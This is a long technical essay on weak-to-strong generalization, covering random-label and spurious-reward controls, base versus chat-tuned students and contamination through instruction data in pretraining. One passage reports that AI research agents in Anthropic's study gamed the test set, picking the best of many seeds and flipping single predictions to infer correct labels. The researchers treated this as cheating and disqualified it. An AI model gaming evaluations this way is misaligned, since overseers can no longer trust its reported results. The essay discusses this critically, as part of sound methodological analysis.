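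The information in weak labels can itself identify the task, because the labels can fit one concept better than others. Random labels can't do this. A student that does better with weak labels than with random ones has therefore learned something from them, but possibly only which concept the researchers had in mind.

It also matters whether the random labels are in a prompt or in a fine-tuning run. In a prompt, the student can take the format from the examples and ignore the labels. In fine-tuning, every label changes the weights. If p is the student's probability for the correct answer, z its log-odds and L the cross-entropy loss, the average push from labels with accuracy q is

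$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{dL}{dz}\right] = p - q$$

Training moves p, the student's probability of the correct answer, towards q, the fraction of labels that are correct. Random labels have a q of 0.5, so they move even the most confident answers towards 50%, and in a long training run, chance variation in the labels can determine which side of 50% an answer ends on. Labels that are right 65% of the time, with errors scattered at random, move p towards 0.65, which still favors the correct answer.

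The same random labels could help a student in a short prompt and damage it in a long fine-tuning run. If fine-tuning on random labels lowers the comparison student's original ability, weak labels will look more informative than they are. Reporting the student's score before training guards against this error.

### Random labels in a prompt

Min and colleagues made the idea widely known in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, and accuracy on many classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell.

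Shrivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on the four yes-or-no tasks that Wen and colleagues had used for ICM. They used base Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. They put a few training examples in each prompt and randomly labelled half of them "True" and half "False". Drawing each label independently gave similar results, so the results did not depend on the even split.

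With two examples per prompt, random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a long prompt of correct labels. This range excludes the author gender task, where random labels hurt performance.

| Task | Random labels compared with zero-shot | Random labels compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Significantly better with one example | Within 1 point |
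| GSM8K | About 10 points better with four examples | At most about 61%, against 68% |
| TruthfulQA | About 13 points better with four examples | Lower |
| Author gender | Significantly worse | Lower |

The Alpaca result is striking because the task is so close to reward modelling. One example with a meaningless label helped almost as much as several with correct labels. The 70-billion-parameter base model apparently had trouble recognising the task, not judging the replies. If so, much of a chat-tuned student's advantage on such a task may come from already recognising it.

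The published figures imply a zero-shot score of about 51% on GSM8K. Correct labels raised it by 17 points and random labels by 10, so 7 points of the gain required more than random labels.

Small changes to the prompt can affect these numbers. The prompts in the original ICM code ended with a space, which makes a Llama model predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly and random-label accuracy more, so a comparison that kept the space would have understated the effect of random labels.

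### Labels from the student itself

The missing points on GSM8K might seem to require a supervisor, but the student can supply many of them itself. Shrivastava and colleagues call the method bootstrapping:

1. The model answers a random subset of the training questions with a zero-shot prompt.
2. The researchers put eight of these answers in a new prompt, half "True" and half "False", and the model answers another subset.
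3. They put 128 of the newer answers in the prompt for each test question. Alternatively, they use 32 to label more training questions, then fine-tune the model on those labels.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't improve much until after at least two rounds. There was little room for improvement on Alpaca. Starting from random labels rather than zero-shot answers made little difference. When the researchers also removed contradictions between answers after each round, prompting recovered 83–100% of the gap.

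They also fine-tuned each model on its own predictions, made after it had seen a few examples with random labels in its prompt. The random labels appeared only in the prompt and were not used as training labels. This recovered 62–96% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

For weak-to-strong experiments, this is a stricter baseline than the student's zero-shot score. A supervisor contributes something only if the student couldn't have reached the same accuracy by training on its own labels.

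Shrivastava and colleagues warn against reading too much into the high percentages. Some of the TruthfulQA result may come from leakage, because the consistency rule for that dataset uses the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires the model to accept all three or reject all three, so if one is obviously wrong, the model must reject the other two as well. The datasets were also unusually convenient, with about as many true as false items, an objective answer for every item, and no other feature more prominent than the truth.

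### Tasks that the questions do not reveal

Wen and colleagues built a task whose labeling rule no model could guess. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. The instructions were only to pick the better poem. ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than chance, though the model could surely have spotted the word "sun" if asked.

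Random labels could not have revealed this preference either. A weak supervisor's labels probably could have if they followed the rule fairly often, and the student would then have applied the rule better than its supervisor. The pirate experiments of Somerstep and colleagues are a real example, because only the weak answers showed that the researchers wanted pirate talk.

Weak labels are therefore most useful when the student has the ability but would not choose the intended behaviour on its own. They could also help when a rival feature is more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues tested prompting and probing methods on datasets with such features, and all the methods performed worse. Labels that track the truth could steer a student away from the rival feature, but human supervisors may hold the mistaken belief that makes it prominent. Their labels would then teach the student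 the wrong concept.

### Better supervisors, better students

If weak labels only named the task, a student would reach the same accuracy s with any supervisor. With w as the supervisor's accuracy and c as the ceiling, PGR would then change with w as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial w} = -\frac{c-s}{(c-w)^2}$$

If weak labels only named the task, the student's performance would not depend on the supervisor's. A better supervisor would then lower performance gap recovered (PGR) whenever the student was below the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found instead that PGR rose with supervisor size on both the language tasks and chess, so the labels must have done more than name the task.

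*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* allows a more direct comparison because it trains the same base student, Qwen-14B, with two different supervisors. Everything else about the plain fine-tuning runs is the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | GPT-2 as supervisor | Its student | Qwen-1.8B as supervisor | Its student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
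| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 |

Changing the supervisor raised the student's accuracy by 9 to 15 points. The better labels may have taught the student more, or the worse labels may have done more damage to what it already knew. Both explanations fit the results. A run with random labels and the student's score before training would help to separate them.

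Errors that follow a pattern should harm the student most. When a supervisor is usually wrong about one kind of question, q is below 0.5 for those questions and training pulls the student towards the wrong answer, whereas scattered errors tend to cancel out. This fits early experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which students did better when the label errors were harder to imitate.

In chess, the content of the labels seems to have mattered a great deal. With the smallest supervisors, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, although they presumably knew more chess. Results improved when Burns and colleagues put two intermediate-sized models between supervisor and student, each learning from the one before. The extra steps would have added little if the first labels had already named the task adequately. The same method brought only small improvements in preliminary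 tests on language tasks, and none in reward modelling.

### When the student overrules its supervisor

The main purpose of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was to avoid weak labels where the student doesn't need them. A classifier estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the training label. Otherwise the weak label stays, with a 10% contribution from the labels of similar questions.

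On every task, this did better than using all the weak labels. With GPT-2 as supervisor, accuracy rose by 5.4 points on SciQ, 2.8 on BoolQ and 3.1 on CosmosQA. With Qwen-1.8B, it rose by about 2.5 points on each. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which trusts the student indiscriminately, was riskier. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor, with a PGR of −11%.

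Part of the gain from replacing weak labels came from the correct labels used to train the classifier, so the gain doesn't establish that weak labels are harmful wherever the student already knows the answer. Those correct labels came from ARC, the set of grade-school questions. The paper also tests a student that trained on the ARC data and kept all the weak labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, adding the ARC data alone produced 1.9 of the 2.5 points gained on SciQ, 1.7 of 2.5 on BoolQ and 0.9 of 2.5 on CosmosQA. Replacing weak labels with the student's own answers added the rest, which could easily be noise.

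The replacement at least did no harm, so the weak labels were unnecessary on questions that the student appeared to know. They still mattered on other questions, since switching the weak model from GPT-2 to Qwen-1.8B improved the student by 7 to 15 points even with the selective method.

The method also depends on knowing when to trust the student. The paper scores the classifier by how well it ranks known above unknown questions, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 89 on SciQ and about 80 on the other two tasks, but 48 on GSM8K. The paper describes this as a degree of generalisation, although the classifier did no better than chance on mathematics.

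### Rewards that ignore the answer

A similar question arises in reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those with above-average rewards. Normally a program rewards correct answers, but they also tried rewards with little or no connection to correctness. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training.

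| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards gave the model no information about which answers were right, yet produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues attribute much of this gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Before the experiment, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to more than 90%.

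Much of the gain was available without training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points. Replacing the usual prompt with meaningless Latin placeholder text raised accuracy to 68.8%, 19 points above the starting score and nearly as good as training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise this paper and others for reporting lower scores for untrained models than official releases or standardised evaluations do. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

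The effect also did not appear in most other models. Llama and OLMo models usually did not improve or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the Qwen model's training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The 2026 revision of the paper warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

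Researchers still disagree about what causes these gains. GRPO limits, or clips, how far one update can change the probability of a word, and Shao and colleagues calculate that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation and attributes the gains to the model's existing accuracy, since a better model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training triggers recall of memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review that considers the question open, cites a test as evidence for contamination. When models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%.

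Memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards also raised scores on newly generated arithmetic problems. It tested OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from different points in training. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. A little later, once training had moved to more task-focused text, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

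The later result came mainly from four lucky runs out of eight. Across the twelve versions from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. The average is the fair measure because identifying a lucky run requires the correct answers.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The model had no questions to learn from and no informative rewards, so the gain came from the instruction and template. The best run isn't typical, but it shows how much naming the task can sometimes achieve.

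### Random controls on chat-tuned models

The weak-to-strong studies of chat-tuned students described earlier compare weak labels with correct labels, the student's own answers or its starting score, but not with random labels. The toy experiment by Geng and colleagues comes close to testing this. Preference pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed their small chat model, so the large effect of pairs with unequal numbers came from the information in the preferences.

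Shao and colleagues trained several chat-tuned models with random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards. The instruction-tuned OLMo2-7B-SFT, like its base version, gained little from random rewards. The chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly improved with any reward, even one for correct answers. The researchers suspect that earlier reinforcement learning had already brought these two models to their limit.

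The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 21 points from rewards assigned by coin flip. The contrast with its chat version would be expected if chat training had already brought out the same ability. But the chat version's runs lasted about 100 steps instead of 300, and random rewards tend to work slowly. Tülu 3 8B, another chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning, behaved much like its base model, so not all such models are saturated.

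Mao and colleagues left chat-tuned models out of their study because earlier post-training would have made the results harder to interpret. In a weak-to-strong experiment, that earlier training is a reason to include them. If random labels help the base version of a student but not the chat version, chat training has probably already taught the format and the kind of question. Any gain over the chat version's own starting score is then better evidence that the weak labels add information than an equal gain in the base version.

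## Are base models a cleaner test?

Using base models as students removes one possible confound, earlier training as an assistant. Base models also tend to start with lower scores, so weak labels have more room to make a difference. But the pretraining text of some popular base models now includes instructions, questions with answers and text written by chatbots, so a "base" student may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. It may also differ too much from the models that people will one day have to supervise, which could well have had chat training already.

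### The case for base students

A base student has had no preference training, so such training can't explain a good score on reward modelling. A base student also tends to perform poorly when simply prompted, as the Llama base models that Wen and colleagues used for ICM did, so weak labels have room to help. A chat-tuned student that starts near its ceiling has less room to improve, and a small gain is hard to distinguish from noise.

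EleutherAI found that the main 2023 weak-to-strong result also holds for an open base student. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model one-sixteenth the size. It measured ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A bias towards "yes" on every question doesn't lower this measure as long as the student still scores the true items higher, so using it removes part of the format problem.

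PGR was positive on all 21 datasets with a gap to recover. The four with near-perfect scores were OpenBookQA and three parts of ETHICS. A shortcut in the data seems more likely than a model with half a billion parameters mastering moral judgement, though EleutherAI does not discuss the cause.

Several attempts to improve on these results failed. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this gave no consistent gain. Using simple classifiers on the student's activations to filter or replace doubtful labels mostly made results worse. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge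 about these tasks.

That may be right for these datasets, but the evidence is indirect. The failure of a few methods doesn't show that every other method would fail. The students also weren't trained on the weak labels alone, because EleutherAI's default confidence loss gave equal weight to the weak label and the student's own guess. And the replication had no prompted score or random-label control, so it shows that a second base student can beat its supervisor but not how much the content of the labels contributed.

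### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a more ambitious test, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a base student on weak labels. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was wide, the supervisor was better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours.

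The student had three yes-or-no tasks. In the first, it predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In the second, it judged whether a maths solution was correct, and in the third, whether a program was correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another from a different or harder source. The maths training questions, for example, came from a large public collection, and the second maths test set came from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

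Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

1. training the student on all the weak labels;
2. training it only on labels that the supervisor was confident about;
3. unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own zero-shot answers;
4. reinforcement learning that teaches the student to write critiques, which then help the supervisor to judge.

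The fifth baseline was Anthropic's optimised zero-shot prompt. On the chat task, the best PGR from the seven days of tuning was 0.23, and most baselines across the three tasks reached only about 0.2.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared findings on a forum. After five days, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000. A base student seemed to have learned almost as much from a supervisor an eighth of its size as it could from correct labels.

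It is less clear how much of this came from the supervisor. Among the five methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail, the most successful had a PGR of 0.93 and worked roughly as follows:

1. A probe searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. It uses no labels, only the requirement that the verdict should reverse when the two replies swap places.
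2. The probe cannot tell which end of the direction means "better", so the weak labels settle this by majority.
3. The student trains briefly on the weak labels, mostly those that agree with the probe.
4. The method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.
5. Sixteen students trained in this way combine their predictions.

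The second and third steps use the weak labels. The second needs only one bit of information, and the fourth needs no labels. Much of the 0.93 may therefore have come from judgements that the base student could already make.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained student to pick the better of two replies, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It then treats the weak labels as noisy evidence and estimates how reliable they are for different kinds of example. Where the labels seem unreliable, it uses the student's own answer instead.

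A third method relied much less on the student's own predictions and still reached 0.68. It trained the student for two passes on the half of the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then for three gentler passes on all of them. This is the study's best sign that weak labels alone can improve a base student a lot. But the study had no random-label baseline, so some of the 0.68 could still come from learning the answer format.

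All these scores are probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the researchers call the test set "essentially" a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others changed one prediction at a time to learn the correct label from the change in score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but picking the best of hundreds of attempts by test score inflates the score of even a legitimate method.

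### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to maths and code, allowing changes only to their settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

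The second method's failure is informative because the student had no separate chat training. Its prompted ability helped produce a high PGR on maths, as a chat-tuned student's might, but the same method did harm on code, where the student had less prompted ability. Choosing a base student therefore doesn't ensure that a high PGR comes from the weak labels, particularly if the method uses the student's own answers.

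In a final trial, the team used the 0.78 method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on helpfulness comparisons, with the infrastructure Anthropic uses for its products. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement calls the 0.78 method the agents' most effective, which doesn't match the scores in the research post.

The researchers attribute the failure to the base model's preferences between the answers "A" and "B", which were too weak to correct the supervisor's errors. They suspect the way they asked was at fault, since they had not let the model reason first or compared the probabilities of longer continuations. This is plausible, because the ICM researchers had already turned the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet into a working reward model. The model could probably judge replies, but its single-letter answers didn't show this. A chat-tuned version might have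 answered more clearly and the trial might have succeeded, but that success would have been partly due to the chat training.

Although the student in the main experiment was a base model, the experiment was not free of assistant training, because the supervisor was a chat model that the researchers then fine-tuned on correct labels. Its chat training may have improved its labels, especially on the chat task, and those labels could have passed some of what it had learned about human preferences to the student. This is a smaller problem than a chat-tuned student would be, because PGR already accounts for the supervisor's score and weak labels are meant to transfer the supervisor's knowledge.

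### Instruction data in pretraining

Developers usually call a model "base" when it has had no separate post-training, but its training data may still include more than ordinary text.

Alibaba's Qwen models, which researchers often use as students, are a good example. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Qwen Technical Report* that they put "high-quality instruction data" into the pretraining of the first generation because earlier work had found that it improves zero-shot and few-shot performance. They removed any instruction that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test sets they planned to use, but said they could not feasibly do this for every possible task. This filtering therefore doesn't protect someone who later tests a Qwen base model on a different dataset. Qwen-14B, the base student in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appears to be a first-generation model.

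The student in Anthropic's study belongs to a later generation, Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of the 36 trillion pretraining tokens, in formats including textbooks, code, questions with answers, and instructions. Instructions could be a small share of the generated tokens, but even 1% of one trillion tokens would be ten billion.

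Chatbots have also written some of this material. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers had a 480-billion-parameter instruct model write questions and answers about web pages they gave it. The same model acted as the teacher in long, multi-turn coding sessions. This took place in midtraining, a later stage of pretraining on smaller amounts of selected text.

The most detailed account is *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and lists the models' midtraining data. The model was still called a base model after this stage, although 6.1% of the stage's 100 billion tokens were instructions with answers, 13.9% were synthetic questions and answers, and 8.3% were traces of step-by-step reasoning. The instructions came from the data that turned a Llama base model into the assistant Tülu 3 and from Flan, whose predecessor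 shares at least six datasets with the weak-to-strong experiments of 2023.

The Olmo team midtrained one model with the instructions and reasoning traces and another without them, on the same number of tokens. The model that had them did better on every group of tests, averaging 50.7 compared with 48.8 overall and 48.7 compared with 43.1 in maths. The experiment changed both kinds of data at once, so it doesn't show what the instructions did by themselves, and the reasoning traces probably explain much of the improvement in maths. But it shows that developers can give a base model some of the benefits of post-training by including this data in midtraining.

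Midtraining data can also expose a base model to correct labels before the weak-to-strong experiment begins. When the Olmo team searched its midtraining data for benchmark questions, it found complete validation and test sets, many of them in Flan. It removed all the matches, including more than 60,000 training examples from one reading test, but it searched only for benchmarks in its own evaluation suite.

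Removing the leaked questions lowered performance on some reading and maths tests, which suggests that they had helped there. But on GSM8K the model did better after the removal, even though the entire dataset had leaked. The Olmo team cites the developers of another model, who had seen the same thing and thought the cause was that the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. Finding a dataset in a base student's pretraining text is therefore a reason to suspect that the score is too high, but it doesn't prove it.

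Suspicion of Qwen seems justified. Lambert calls contamination "a substantial confounding variable" in many early reinforcement-learning studies that used Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. He adds that nobody can prove exactly why these models behave as they do, because the developers have not released the data.

### Some base models already answer like assistants

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models answer a question rather than merely continue the text. They gave several models 500 questions from the MATH training set, with no instructions or examples, and had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a "nearly pure" base model. It and the Llama model answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between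 a user and an assistant.

The Qwen2.5 models didn't need this kind of description, and including it could sharply reduce accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four kinds of prompt and no further training.

| Prompt | MATH-500 | Average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples first | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own chat format | 50.6 | 26.5 |
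| A described conversation with reasoning tags | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Few-shot prompting normally helps a base model, but Qwen2.5-Math did worse with it than with the bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make it resemble an instruction-tuned model already. This is only a hypothesis, though they note that its pretraining data included data from a chat model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also observes that Qwen2.5 models follow instructions well "even as base models".

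If researchers used the described conversation to measure this student's starting score on MATH-500 in a weak-to-strong experiment, they would record 0%, and a rise to 69% would look like a large gain from weak supervision. If they used the bare question instead, the same final score would show no gain.

Other base students do have to learn the format. In an extreme case, the Olmo team added the special markers that separate chat turns to its midtraining data. The resulting base model kept writing the markers in its answers and scored zero on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for a model trained without them. The team attributes the drop mainly to the grading script, which could no longer read the answers. When ordinary text replaced the markers in the training data, the model scored 46.0%, so the chat layout itself caused little of the drop. A few hundred labels of any quality might have been enough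 to recover the almost 50 points lost to this detail of format.

### What pretraining has already settled

Even a base student without any instruction data has already learned a great deal in pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested how much this contributes in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) by repeating a weak-to-strong experiment at different points in a student's pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The task was to predict which answers are more helpful or more harmless.

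At the earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of Pythia, the student did not beat its supervisor. It improved as pretraining went on, then levelled off and fluctuated. Pythia is a useful student because its developers trained it on a text collection from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbot output cannot explain its success.

Yao and colleagues kept the student's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. The weak labels could therefore only pick out a direction in the representations that pretraining had produced, not add new knowledge to the model. This is a very clear case of elicitation, at least on reward modelling.

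The researchers also found that a student did better with weak labels when a linear probe could read the concept more accurately from its activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's performance between checkpoints. The student was also a linear classifier, so the two measurements were bound to be closely related, which makes the figure less impressive.

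Their theory describes the process with a much simpler model, in which pretraining finds the main direction in the data and weak supervision then adjusts it. For a student that starts close enough to the correct concept, the expected squared error after T training steps is at most about

$$r^{T} D_0 + (1-r^{T})\,D_\infty, \qquad 0<r<1$$

D₀ is the largest starting error from which the theory guarantees success. D∞ is the level where the error settles, which grows with the supervisor's bias. As T increases, the first term shrinks and the second dominates. Without pretraining, the student would start too far from the correct concept and fail even with correct labels. The theory does not cover chat training, but one could think of it as a second move towards the correct concept. A chat-tuned student would then have an advantage that shrinks as it trains on weak labels.

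In a second theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ask how a model can improve without outside labels, as in ICM. They answer that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior", where the prior is the probabilities that the model assigns before it sees any labels for the task. They define the coherence χ of a whole set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of its probability under the model, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. Writing the answers down then takes −χ bits.

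Suppose that a learner has N correctly labelled examples and looks for answers that fit the labels and are also coherent. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2G+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G=-2\chi(\text{correct answers})+\log_2 e$$

As an invented example, let N be 10,000 and δ be 0.05. The guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits to describe under the pretrained model, but only about 37% if they take 1,000 bits. With the same labels, the guaranteed accuracy is therefore much higher when pretraining has already made the correct answers probable.

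The formula assumes correct labels, so it doesn't directly describe a weak-to-strong experiment. It also gives a worst case rather than a prediction. But EleutherAI had offered a similar explanation for weak labels, in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts out more inclined towards the truth than towards those habits.

If this is right, base and chat-tuned students differ in degree. Both are already biased towards some sets of answers before training on the supervisor's labels, and the labels help select among them. Chat training shifts this bias, usually towards answers that people like. A base student's bias comes from human writing, including leaked answers, so its gain is no purer a measure of what the supervisor taught it than a chat-tuned student's gain.

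### Which student is more realistic?

Anthropic describes its student as a capable model that has not yet been fine-tuned to give its best answers. This matches Burns and colleagues' plan to apply weak supervision straight after pretraining.

Current practice is rather different. The larger Qwen3 models, for example, went through four stages of post-training. The first two taught reasoning, with long worked solutions and then reinforcement learning on maths and code. The third mixed examples with and without reasoning, and only the fourth applied reinforcement learning across general tasks. If people's fallible judgements enter mainly at such a late stage, the model that receives them is already a competent assistant. The important question is then whether weak supervision makes that assistant better or worse, which experiments on base students cannot test. The chat-tuned students that lost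 accuracy by copying weak answers may be closer to the real problem than the base students that gained accuracy.

On the other hand, today's chat-tuned students have had help that a superhuman model could not get. People could judge most of the answers in their training data. Some students also learned from stronger models, which the most capable model in the world cannot do. For example, the Qwen team trained its smaller Qwen3 models largely by having them learn from the bigger ones, the reverse of weak supervision. So although it is realistic for a student to have been post-trained, what it learned about the test from that training may not be realistic.

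This objection still partly applies to base students. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both probably stronger than Olmo 3 itself.

A base student, preferably one whose developers have published its training data, is usually better for an experiment about where a gain comes from. A chat-tuned student is better for an experiment about what weak feedback does to a working assistant. Every row of the table depends on researchers reporting the student's score before training.

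| Student | What a gain over its starting score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without instruction data | Training on weak labels can make ability from ordinary pretraining usable | How much of the gain is format, or whether a finished assistant would also gain |
| Base model with instruction data | The gain does not depend on separate post-training | Whether the instructions, reasoning traces or leaked labels made it possible |
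| Chat-tuned model | Weak labels can improve a working assistant | Whether they could have brought out the same ability without chat training |

Anthropic's study would suit a direct comparison of base and post-trained students, because Qwen3-4B also has a post-trained version that could learn from the same weak labels. The comparison would still mix two effects, since the post-trained version was trained to act as an assistant and also learned from larger models. Separating these effects would require post-training Qwen3-4B-Base again without help from a stronger model.

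## Can any weak-to-strong test be clean?

Researchers can keep chat training out of a weak-to-strong test by using a student that never had any. Ruling out all earlier training on similar tasks is much harder, because models usually acquire an ability by training on something close to it. The cleanest experiment so far uses image models, and even its students learned from pictures that people had chosen.

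### Able, but never trained to show it

A student needs to have the ability before the experiment starts. If it doesn't, there is nothing to elicit, and any improvement comes from teaching. But earlier training must not have taught the student to show the ability when someone asks, or the weak labels will have little left to do. A clean test therefore needs three results:

1. The strong ceiling is well above the weak supervisor's score, so the student can do the task.
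2. The student scores close to chance with a plain prompt and with random labels, so nothing has brought the ability out yet.
3. A comparison student without the relevant pretraining learns much less from the same weak labels, so the labels alone cannot teach the task.

Language models rarely meet both of the first two conditions. They learn abilities by predicting text in which people use those abilities, so a model that can do a task has usually been trained on examples of people doing it.

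The third condition exists because a student can beat its supervisor just by averaging out the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read a language model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student became substantially more accurate than its weak labels when they were made by flipping correct labels at random, but hardly improved on equally accurate labels from a smaller classifier that it could imitate exactly. In principle, even a student that knew nothing about a task could average out random errors if the task was simple enough and it had enough labels.

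Even with a clean student, a test can understate the student's ability if the errors in its labels are easy to copy. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the students presumably knew as much as before.

The first condition is also hard to confirm, because training on correct labels may teach the task as well as elicit it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate teaching from elicitation, since both can improve the curves as the data grow. The paper proposes a measure based on how many bits it takes to record the labels one after another while the model learns from them. It develops this measure with proofs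 and toy models, so it is not yet an established test for large students.

Learning speed is a rougher clue. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on the identifiers of medical terms learned the ones it already partly knew sooner, and the best-known took about four to eight passes through the data. A student that improves after very few weak labels is therefore more likely to be using knowledge it already had, though it could also be learning the answer format.

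### A preference that only labels can reveal

Wen and colleagues' poem-ranking test, which uses a hidden preference for poems that mention the sun, fully meets the second condition. They designed the test to be impossible without labels, and ICM did no better than chance on it.

Chat training would not help a student predict this particular preference either, even if it gave the student stronger leanings about poetry than a base student has. If the chat-tuned or the base student did better than chance after training on weak labels, the content of the labels would have to be the cause.

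However, the labels would teach the student a preference that requires only the ability to recognise a word. A classifier with no pretraining could probably learn the same rule by counting words, so the test fails the third condition. Success would show that a student can work out a simple rule from noisy examples, but it would be little evidence of whether weak labels can bring out what a model knows about things like errors in a proof.

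Most useful tasks lie between this one and a familiar benchmark. In these tasks, the student has the right concept, but a prompt doesn't reliably elicit it.

### Image models that never saw a label

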